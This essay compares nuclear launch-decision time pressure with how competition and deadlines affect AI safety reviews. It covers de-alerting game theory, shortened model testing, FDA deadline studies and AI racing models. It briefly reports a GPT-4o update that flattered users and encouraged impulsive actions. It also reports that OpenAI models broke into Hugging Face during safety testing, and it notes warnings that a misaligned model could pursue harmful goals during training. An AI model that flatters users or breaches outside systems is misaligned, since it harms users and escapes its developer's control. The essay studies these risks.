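Washington and Moscow set up their hotline, a direct link between their governments, in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of innocent activities that might look alarming. Since 1987 each has run a 24-hour communications centre, and under a 1988 agreement these centres pass on notices of ballistic missile launches. On 11 September 2001, American officials used the link to assure Russia that their sudden security alert was not preparation for an attack.

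These links give officials a reason to doubt an alarm, or remove the cause of an alarm before anyone raises one, but they don't lengthen a missile's flight time. A notice may still fail, as Norway's did before its 1995 rocket launch.

More ambitious projects have gone badly. In 1997 the two countries agreed to build two satellites that would send the same launch data to both governments, but cost overruns and friction between the organisations involved ended the project by 2004. In 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a joint centre for warning data. A dispute over legal liability for American contractors delayed it for years, and it had still not opened when Ford wrote in 2010. He thought both governments could have solved such problems if they had cared enough.

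### What Congress asked for

In its defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress asked for a study of "options to increase the time the President has to make a decision" about using nuclear weapons. The House had wanted a study on reducing the role of launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate broadened the question. The Pentagon assigned the study to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a federally funded research centre. For the study, Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 specialists, held a workshop and tried out ideas in two table-top exercises.

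Nuclear planners considered four ways to relieve time pressure: giving the president more time, using the available time better, reducing the need to decide quickly, and removing the option to fire quickly. The table summarises their main proposals.

| Option | Benefit | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for signs of an attack in preparation | Advisers start work before any missile flies | Analysts may misread what they see |
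| Improve missile sensors | The president has a better chance of escaping | Even perfect sensors add only seconds or minutes |
| Assess damage faster after a nuclear strike | Planners have longer to prepare a response | The information comes from many sources |
| Write a crisis handbook | Officials know their roles in advance | Staff must keep it up to date |
| Train senior advisers | Nobody has to learn the procedures in a crisis | Busy officials may attend once and rely too much on that exercise |
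| Make forces harder to destroy | The president loses less by waiting | Mobile missiles are costly and politically unpopular |
| Build fast non-nuclear weapons | The president has an alternative to a nuclear strike | Rivals may enlarge their nuclear forces |
| Strengthen communications | The president worries less about losing contact | The work competes with other military needs |
| Give up prompt launch | A president can't fire in haste | Deterrence may weaken, and a crisis may start a race to restore readiness |

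Chambers and colleagues recommended adopting, developing or at least considering every option except the last. They thought better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit for the least money. They also gave priority to survivable forces and communications, earlier signs of attack and faster assessment afterwards. They believed the ability to fire promptly helps deter attack and is worth keeping.

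This advice fits the cases they considered most likely. A president responding to a nuclear strike in a regional war might have hours or days, and practised advisers could use that time well. The advice does less to address the objection Pentagon analysts raised in 1978, that nobody should have to decide in minutes.

The choice of interviewees, who included retired heads of Strategic Command and current and former defence officials, may also have favoured the existing system. The researchers acknowledged that many of their conclusions were subjective. They wanted later studies to hear more from former senior political leaders, who are closer to the decision-maker's position.

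### Taking missiles off alert

Taking a missile off alert, or "de-alerting" it, means making a change that someone must reverse before anyone can fire it. The simplest method uses a safety switch inside each American silo, which keeps the missile's motor from igniting while maintenance crews are at work. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 older ICBMs off alert, and crews used this switch to do it within two days. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites an estimate by Blair that crews could take that many missiles off alert in about half a day and put them back on just as quickly. Removing the warheads would take longer to reverse and be easier for another country to verify.

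The 1991 order shows that the method works, but Ford doubts that it shows much more, because the United States was getting rid of those missiles anyway. It also kept other missiles ready to fire.

The most serious objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could set off a race to put them back on. If one side suspects the other of getting its missiles ready, it will want to get its own ready first, because the winner could attack while the loser was still unprepared. Sceptics compare this with 1914, when Germany wanted early victories before Russia finished its slower mobilisation, so one country's decision to mobilise was close to a decision for war. AI developers who pause together could face a similar rush to restart.

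This objection has persuaded several administrations. Barack Obama promised as a candidate to take missiles off "hair-trigger alert", but in its 2010 nuclear review his administration kept nearly all ICBMs on alert, warning that an enemy might attack before re-alerting was complete. Chambers and colleagues agreed in 2019, adding that crews who no longer trained for daily alert would lose practice and make more mistakes when they returned to it. The Biden administration also kept the option to launch under attack in its 2022 review.

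The Trump administration is conducting a new review. *Pentagon plots new nuclear options for Trump* (Phillips, 2026) relayed an NBC report in August that a classified strategy led by the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby could add options for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for regional wars. The Pentagon was still reviewing its strategy in early October, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026). More options would not in themselves give a president more time to decide.

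### Would a stand-down start a race?

The two-player example used earlier for AI developers can test this objection. Suppose two countries have both stood down, and each must choose whether to stay down or re-alert. The payoffs are the same: each gets 10 if both stay down and 4 if both re-alert, but if only one re-alerts, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each will again stay down only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. In a serious crisis neither may be that sure, so the sceptics' objection is reasonable.

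The result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for being caught unready. Let *s* be this payoff and *p* the chance that the rival stays down. Staying down is at least as good as re-alerting if 10*p* + *s*(1 − *p*) ≥ 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2*p* ≥ (4 − *s*)(1 − *p*). If *s* is 2, a country should stay down as long as its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If *s* is 4 or more, the country has no reason to race, because staying down is at least as good whatever the rival does.

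Submarines raise *s* because they can retaliate whether or not the silo missiles are ready. Suppose they raise it to 5 for the United States while it remains 0 for Russia. The United States then stays down whatever Russia does. If Russia understands this, it expects 10 from staying down and 8 from re-alerting, so it stays down too. One side's secure forces can therefore protect both from a race, which supports the Union of Concerned Scientists' view that the United States needn't wait for Russia before taking its silo missiles off alert.

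This works only if Russia could not gain more than 10 by re-alerting and attacking first. Chambers and colleagues fear that Moscow would try to disarm the United States before its forces were ready. But they also say that Russia almost certainly couldn't destroy a large part of those forces unless it became much better at finding submarines. Their objection is weak against a partial stand-down that leaves submarines armed at sea, but much stronger against plans to store submarine warheads on land. The submarines would have to return to port to collect the warheads, and an enemy could sink them there even with conventional weapons.

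Verification offers only limited protection against a race to re-alert. Suppose each side needs 12 hours to re-alert its missiles, and monitors take two hours to notice that the other side has begun. If Russia starts at noon, it is ready at midnight and the United States at 2 a.m., so Russia is ahead for two hours. Faster monitoring could cut that lead to minutes, but Ford points out that it would also start the race sooner, because each side would learn at once that the other had moved. Monitoring also doesn't make the two sides equally fast. If the United States needed 24 hours, Russia would be ahead for 14. Poor monitoring is also dangerous because each side might secretly keep some missiles ready and believe that the other had not.

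The Union of Concerned Scientists would avoid the race by removing launch under attack from American war plans. The United States would then have no reason to re-alert its missiles in a crisis. That is sound as long as the plan holds, but a frightened president could change it, and Russia can't see whether that has happened. Russia could more easily trust the plan to hold if the president would gain little by changing it.

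### Being able to respond later

A president with hidden submarines may still fear waiting if an attack could cut off contact with them. Chambers and colleagues expect that a president would most likely consider nuclear strikes well into a conventional war, after cyberattacks and attacks on satellites had damaged the command network. The president might therefore have to rely on the network when it was weakest.

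This changes the calculation for the United States. Suppose being caught unready is worth 5 if the president's orders can still get through after an attack, and 0 if they can't. With an 80 per cent chance of getting through, the average is 4, just enough to make staying down the better choice whatever Russia does. At 60 per cent the average is 3, and staying down is again the better choice only if the president is at least one-third sure that Russia will do the same. Better communications can therefore prevent a race even if they don't add missiles or give the president more time.

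Winnefeld's delayed order addresses the same fear of losing contact with the forces in a different way, because the president gives the order while the network still works. A safety switch in a silo can prevent a mistaken launch, but it doesn't address that fear. A president who expects to lose contact in half an hour can't use the half-day the switch provides, and has good reason to want the missiles back on alert before the next crisis. Decision-makers can use extra time only if they will still be able to act after waiting.

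## Do competition and deadlines make safety reviews worse?

An AI developer usually has days or months to review a model before release, far longer than a president has to judge a missile warning. Critics say competition is shrinking this time and will let dangerous models through. This view needs separate evidence that competition shortens safety reviews and that shorter reviews miss more problems. A developer might cut its testing time because its tools have improved, regardless of competition, and a quicker review with better tools might find just as many problems.

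Most of the evidence about competition comes from the people who test AI models. Drug regulation is an easier place to study whether hurried reviews miss more safety problems, because researchers can compare hundreds of approvals with the drugs' later safety records.

### From six months to a few days

The best-known account of shortened AI testing is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight people inside and outside OpenAI said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI gave testers six months for GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and they found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. Testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, according to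 City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

If testers still worked at their 2023 speed, a one-week review would have missed the problems that took two months to find in GPT-4. They may be faster now, because they know more about what to look for and can automate more of the work. But newer models can do more, so there is more to check. The testers' accounts are good evidence that review time fell sharply, but they include no example of a danger in o3 that a longer review would have caught.

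There is less evidence about why OpenAI rushed. TechBriefly attributes the rush to OpenAI wanting to stay ahead of competitors such as China's DeepSeek, and City AM names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as competitors. Testers know how long they had but are less likely to know why managers chose a particular date.

The problem persisted in July 2026, when some outside testers said they now had days instead of weeks before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testing groups also often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. Suppose a thorough test takes 200,000 requests and the cap is 10,000 a day. One group needs 20 days, and two groups sharing the connection need 40. If the launch is a week away, even a group with sole access can't finish in time.

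Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that the testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Competition gives a developer a reason to want a short test, and the testers' dependence on the developer makes it hard for them to insist on a longer one. Because of that dependence, even a developer with no rivals could give them too little time.

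Companies sometimes hold a model back despite competition. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its tests. Those results were clear, though, and it is harder to hold a model back when the tests look good and only a few people have doubts.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI faced that situation in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

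The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

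Staff then put the update through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Skills such as maths and coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
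| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions alone were reason enough to withhold the update. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

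The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored use of the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Was the race to blame?

OpenAI's account mentions neither a rival nor a launch deadline. This is only weak evidence that there was no pressure, because a company has little reason to admit that it rushed. But the account shows that a longer review of the same kind probably would not have helped.

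The user trial is the clearest example, because it measured whether people liked the update, and flattery tends to make people like a model more. Suppose 55 per cent of trial users preferred the flattering version. With 100 users, that result could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it would be nearly certain that most users preferred that version, and OpenAI would have been more confident in launching it. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to follow up the experts' doubts, for instance by writing a test for sycophancy.

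Weak decision rules were therefore the more direct cause. The experts had noticed something before the launch, but there was no rule for what to do when their impressions conflicted with good scores. Competition may still have had an indirect effect, since a company competing for users has a reason to weigh their approval heavily.

OpenAI's remedies were mostly changes to the rules. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to measure and user trials looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and describe the known limitations of even small updates. It also planned an extra testing phase with volunteers in some cases. These changes make it easier for a worried tester to stop a launch. But they don't specify how serious a doubt must be to block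 one, so a manager under pressure could still decide that a few uneasy testers were not enough.

### The drug regulator's clock

Drug companies can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the agency was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees that the FDA could spend on more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted time limits. It promised to decide on 90 per cent of applications for "priority" drugs, those that significantly improve on existing treatments, within six months, and on 90 per cent of most other applications within 12 months. After 1997, the 12-month limit fell to 10 months. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines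 Set by Congress*.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that no law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but missing them could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a review has missed its deadline, it can no longer count towards the target, so reviewers have less reason to hurry. If the deadlines influence reviewers, approvals should peak just before them and drop afterwards.

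The researchers found this pattern in data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs under the new system, approval in the sixth month was about eight times as likely as in the fourth and about 12 times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the 12-month limit and the tenth under the 10-month limit. The peak moved with the deadline, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused it.

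### A dispute over boxed warnings

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already studied whether these hurried approvals were less safe, in a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Fourteen per cent of the drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "boxed" warning, the agency's most serious kind, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

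The FDA said the data contained errors and published its own. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but replied that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch," according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected figures and the FDA's each cover 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 226 others.

| Later safety problem | Near a deadline | Other approvals |
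|---|---|---|
| Either problem, Carpenter's corrected figures | 15% | 5% |
| Withdrawal, FDA figures | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| New boxed warning, FDA figures | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| Either problem, calculated from the FDA's lists | 15% | 10% |

The last row counts a drug once if it appears on both of the FDA's lists, which gives 13 of the 88 drugs and 23 of the 226. The two sides therefore nearly agree about the drugs approved near a deadline, but they disagree about whether 5 or 10 per cent of the other drugs had problems. The conclusion depends on which figure is right, because chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 15 against 5 per cent but could easily produce one of 15 against 10. The FDA calculated that, if deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 19 per cent of the time for withdrawals and about 40 per cent of the time for boxed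 warnings.

The FDA's lists also show that more time doesn't guarantee a safe decision. Of the 19 boxed warnings in the comparison group, 16 went to drugs that needed more than one round of review. Those drugs may have been harder to judge, so the extra rounds may still have been useful.

### Hard cases or hurried ones?

Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the year, the company's experience and how new the drug was. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5 per cent of drugs approved at other times receive a new boxed warning, about 15 per cent of those approved near a deadline would.

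The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but the estimates are imprecise because few drugs receive boxed warnings or are withdrawn. The standard errors imply a plausible range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Harder cases might also take longer to review. If reviewers approve simple drugs early and argue about the risky ones until the deadline, drugs approved near the deadline will have more problems even if nobody hurries. The researchers tried to account for this by matching drugs with similar characteristics, but acknowledged that no such method can rule out every hidden difference.

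Some evidence suggests how deadlines for FDA drug reviews might do harm. The label, which tells doctors about a drug's doses and dangers, is written near the end of a review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that deadlines made them rush the labels and left too little time to consult outside advisers. The agency was also less likely to consult an advisory committee about a drug after the deadlines took effect. A rushed reviewer might therefore make the right decision about approval but give doctors poor instructions.

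Later work by FDA staff, however, found no link between the timing of a drug's approval and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) studied 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Their team included Clark Nardinelli, the economist who had answered Carpenter for the FDA in 2008. The researchers suggested that reviewers might not be able to foresee such problems from the data they have. But the sample had only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with boxed warnings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also left out drugs submitted before late November 1997, which account for six of the 11 withdrawals on the FDA's 2008 list.

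Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. This is compatible with Carpenter's result, because the law brought the FDA more reviewers as well as deadlines. The extra reviewers may have made most reviews safer while the deadlines made some worse.

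### The December rush

Comparing drug approvals by date avoids part of the problem with hard cases, because the date doesn't change how risky a drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined more than 8,000 approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15 per cent of American approvals and 21 per cent of those elsewhere, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in Asia.

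Official targets can't easily explain this, because they run from the date of each application. The researchers knew of no country that judged its regulator on year-end output, and the FDA reports its approvals by a financial year that ends in September. The researchers concluded that staff wanted to finish their pending work.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs. The number of reports per drug was even higher in Decembers with an unusually large share of the year's approvals. This does not seem to be because agencies saved their hardest cases for the end of the year, since December drugs were no more novel than others. Companies are also unlikely to have timed risky applications so that decisions would fall in the December rush, because American drugs due for a decision that month, judging by their application dates, had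 no more reports than usual.

Reports of harm are an imperfect measure, since a widely used drug gets more of them even if it is no more dangerous. The American result held when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely each drug was used. With full controls, though, the basic December estimate for the United States fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the European one met it comfortably.

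They also estimated how many deaths the hurried reviews might cause. About 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the European Union, each with about 240 extra reports, come to roughly 18,500. If 7.6 per cent of those reports involve a death, as in the American data, the total is about 1,400 deaths a year. This assumes that the hurried review caused every extra death reported, which nobody can establish from such reports. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The researchers suggested a "holding tank" as one remedy, in which regulators would look again in January at drugs they had approved in the December rush.

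The December rush happened without a rival, so ending competition between AI developers would not by itself end hurried reviews. A company can create the same pressure by setting its own launch date or wanting to finish before the holidays.

### From drugs to AI models

The drug research is most useful for AI in showing which work people cut short as a deadline approaches. FDA staff worried about labels and outside advice, which come late in the process. AI developers also leave important work until late, such as fixing problems that testers find and deciding what limits to put on users. Both kinds of reviewer also have a stronger incentive to meet the deadline than to avoid a poor decision, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear and may be hard to trace back to the review.

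The sizes of these effects don't apply to AI reviews. Carpenter and colleagues compared approvals at different points in reviews that lasted months, and didn't measure what happens when a review shrinks from six months to a week. Such a cut could do more damage in AI. A drug company has usually spent five to ten years on human trials before it applies, so a hurried FDA reviewer has less time to read and discuss evidence that already exists. AI testers produce much of their evidence during the review, so a shorter review also leaves them with less evidence.

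The FDA and AI developers also face different pressures. The FDA has no competitor and earns nothing from sales of the drug. A developer reviews its own product and may lose customers if it releases late, so it has more reason to release when in doubt. But it can also call off its own launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas FDA reviewers can't reset their deadlines. The two cases would be more alike if governments set legal deadlines for AI reviews.

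AI developers can also undo some mistakes much faster. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, while the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved near a deadline in May 1999, stayed on the market until September 2004. A quick withdrawal limits the harm from a hasty release if the fault shows up early and the developer still controls the model, but it doesn't help once someone has stolen a copy.

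A drug under review also poses little danger to the public, but an AI model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR had warned in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that staff might misuse a powerful model, or that the model might pursue harmful goals while the developer was still training it or using it internally. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities, at the latest, before their staff use a model widely. After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, went further and argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or in the tests themselves. Postponing the launch gives testers more time but doesn't prevent harm in the meantime.

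## What does an AI developer lose by waiting?

A developer that postpones a launch may lose customers, revenue or its lead over rivals. The smaller the loss, the less it has to trust its rivals before it can justify waiting. Researchers have built several models of how racing affects safety, but there is little direct evidence of how much a developer loses by delaying.

### A race in which caution is slow

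Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down.

The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of building a working AI and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

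Suppose there are two teams, *e* and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. The risk of disaster if it wins also rises by one percentage point, and it wins about half the time, so it loses about 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team lowers its safety level, and its rival does the same. Both have reason to keep going until their safety levels reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are each 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent.

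With *n* teams in the same state of ignorance, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
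| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams and greater enmity both raise the risk, with an exception. If µ is high and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and, with more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reaches a related result: splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

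More surprisingly, information about capabilities can increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to hurry. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.3 above its rival's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win by choosing a level just under 0.2. The rival would then have almost a 20 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3.

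These results depend heavily on µ. When µ is 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of them. That seems to overstate how much a team gains by dropping precautions if computing power and skilled staff mostly decide who leads. When µ is 2, the risk with two fully hostile teams falls from 50 per cent to zero if they know nothing, and from 67 to 42 per cent if they know everything. High enmity is also a strong assumption for ordinary products, since a company that releases an office assistant second can still sell it. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so none of them can wait, watch its rivals and then decide.

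### Models in which developers can wait

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines when developers would deploy AGI in a race already under way. A simplified example shows the main argument. Suppose winning is worth 10 and losing 0, and the first deployment has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each developer loses 100. Going first is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and letting the rival go first is worth 0 − 20 = −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than let the rival do so. If each would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the figures become −190 and −200, and going first is still better by 10. The loss from disaster cancels out of the comparison because both developers bear it whoever goes first.

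Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the winner share the prize, which in this example would remove the advantage of going first if the loser got half. The other is to make the developer that deploys liable for the harm.

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying regardless of what the first developer does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other. Developing a more advanced technology raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm weighs the growth in its future profits from continuing against the risk of losing them all. If another month would raise those profits by 3 per cent but carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster, a firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends by a definite point. If they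 find out too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

This is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong a rival is and so how much they need to hurry, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn that a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop too. But faster news can also do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

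*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the most advanced AI system has moved ahead of it. If that system is three months of full-speed development past the safe level, and safety research moves at half that speed, a pause must last six months before the system is safe. The system remains dangerous in the meantime. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or slow down, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome. Unlike in Tan's model, greater danger encourages restraint, because a firm that slows down can expect its rival to respond. Secret progress weakens this effect by letting a firm build a lead before its rival notices.

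The benefit of a pause may also depend on when it comes. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause at the start of a rapid advance in AI improves the odds of avoiding disaster by about 12 per cent. Moving computing power into safety research during the pause raises the improvement to about 29 per cent. After about 16 months, pausing does more harm than good, because by then the existing model is dangerous and little future risk is left for new knowledge to reduce.

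Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues by contrast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it made little sense to slow down as early as 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about the dangers of later ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows that a later pause can be worth more if stronger models make safety research more productive. Whenever it starts, a pause is worth little unless the developer uses it well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies slowing down that summer still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls".

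### What have delays cost so far?

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, a developer that waits a month may see a rival release two or three models. But frequent releases make any one lead brief, so a developer may lose less by releasing one model late.

A better way to judge what a developer loses by waiting is to compare the delay with its lead. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as its Claude Mythos within six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead, or about an eighth of a 12-month lead. These fractions assume that rivals keep working at the same speed and learn nothing from the leader. The developer could lose more if AI is speeding up its own development. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly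 twice as fast with AI help, so stopping that work for six weeks could lose as much progress as once took almost 12 weeks.

Open-weight models could shorten the lead further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run a copy. Axios reported in July that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap with American ones, but gave no measurement.

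The companies' own statements about their losses are hard to assess. OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Both companies know more about their sales than outsiders do, but a company that has just slowed down has a reason to make its sacrifice look large. Figures on how many customers left during a pause and how many later returned would be more convincing.

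OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can pause briefly and stay in the race. It halted training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported in August, and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. It might have released the model sooner without the halt.

### Why a rise in Anthropic's share price proves little

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85, in early trading (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

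The rise does not show that investors saw no cost in the delay, or that they welcomed it, because the shares had already been moving a great deal. An 8 per cent rise to $98.85 implies a close of about $91.50 the trading day before. The previous week the shares had fallen below $83, the price at which Anthropic first sold them to the public, so they had gained at least 10 per cent in a few days before the announcement. They had also been trading for less than a month, too short a time to establish how much they move on a normal day.

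Investors also had other news to react to. In his essay, Amodei proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some investors may also have expected a longer delay and felt relieved. An analyst would at least have to subtract that day's movement in similar shares to isolate the effect of the delay, and even then could not separate that effect from the effect of the rest of the essay.

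The rise counts against the claim that investors will always punish a company for slowing down. It can't show whether customers will leave, because the delayed model was still months from release.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

A developer's unreleased model loses value as rivals catch up, whereas a president can fire missiles from hidden submarines next week with much the same effect as today. The developer's closest equivalent to those submarines is whatever keeps customers from leaving during a delay, such as the contracts in the two-player example or an older model that is still good enough.

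In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note a worry that advanced AI could eventually locate even submarines, though the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. A developer may therefore not know how large its lead is or how much of it a delay would use up.

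In other respects a developer is better placed than a president, who gets no second chance after a mistaken launch. A developer has more time to decide, can restart training after a pause, and can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It also faces similar decisions repeatedly, so it can learn from mistakes and respond if a rival breaks a promise.

Small risks add up over repeated releases. If each release carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in 20 releases is about 18 per cent. Some decisions also can't be reversed. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, since anyone may have kept a copy. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger before publishing weights than before a release the developer can reverse.

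### Releasing Claude Mythos in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to selected users and widens access later. This can reduce what the developer loses by waiting, because it gains experience, and perhaps revenue, while it holds the model back from everyone else.

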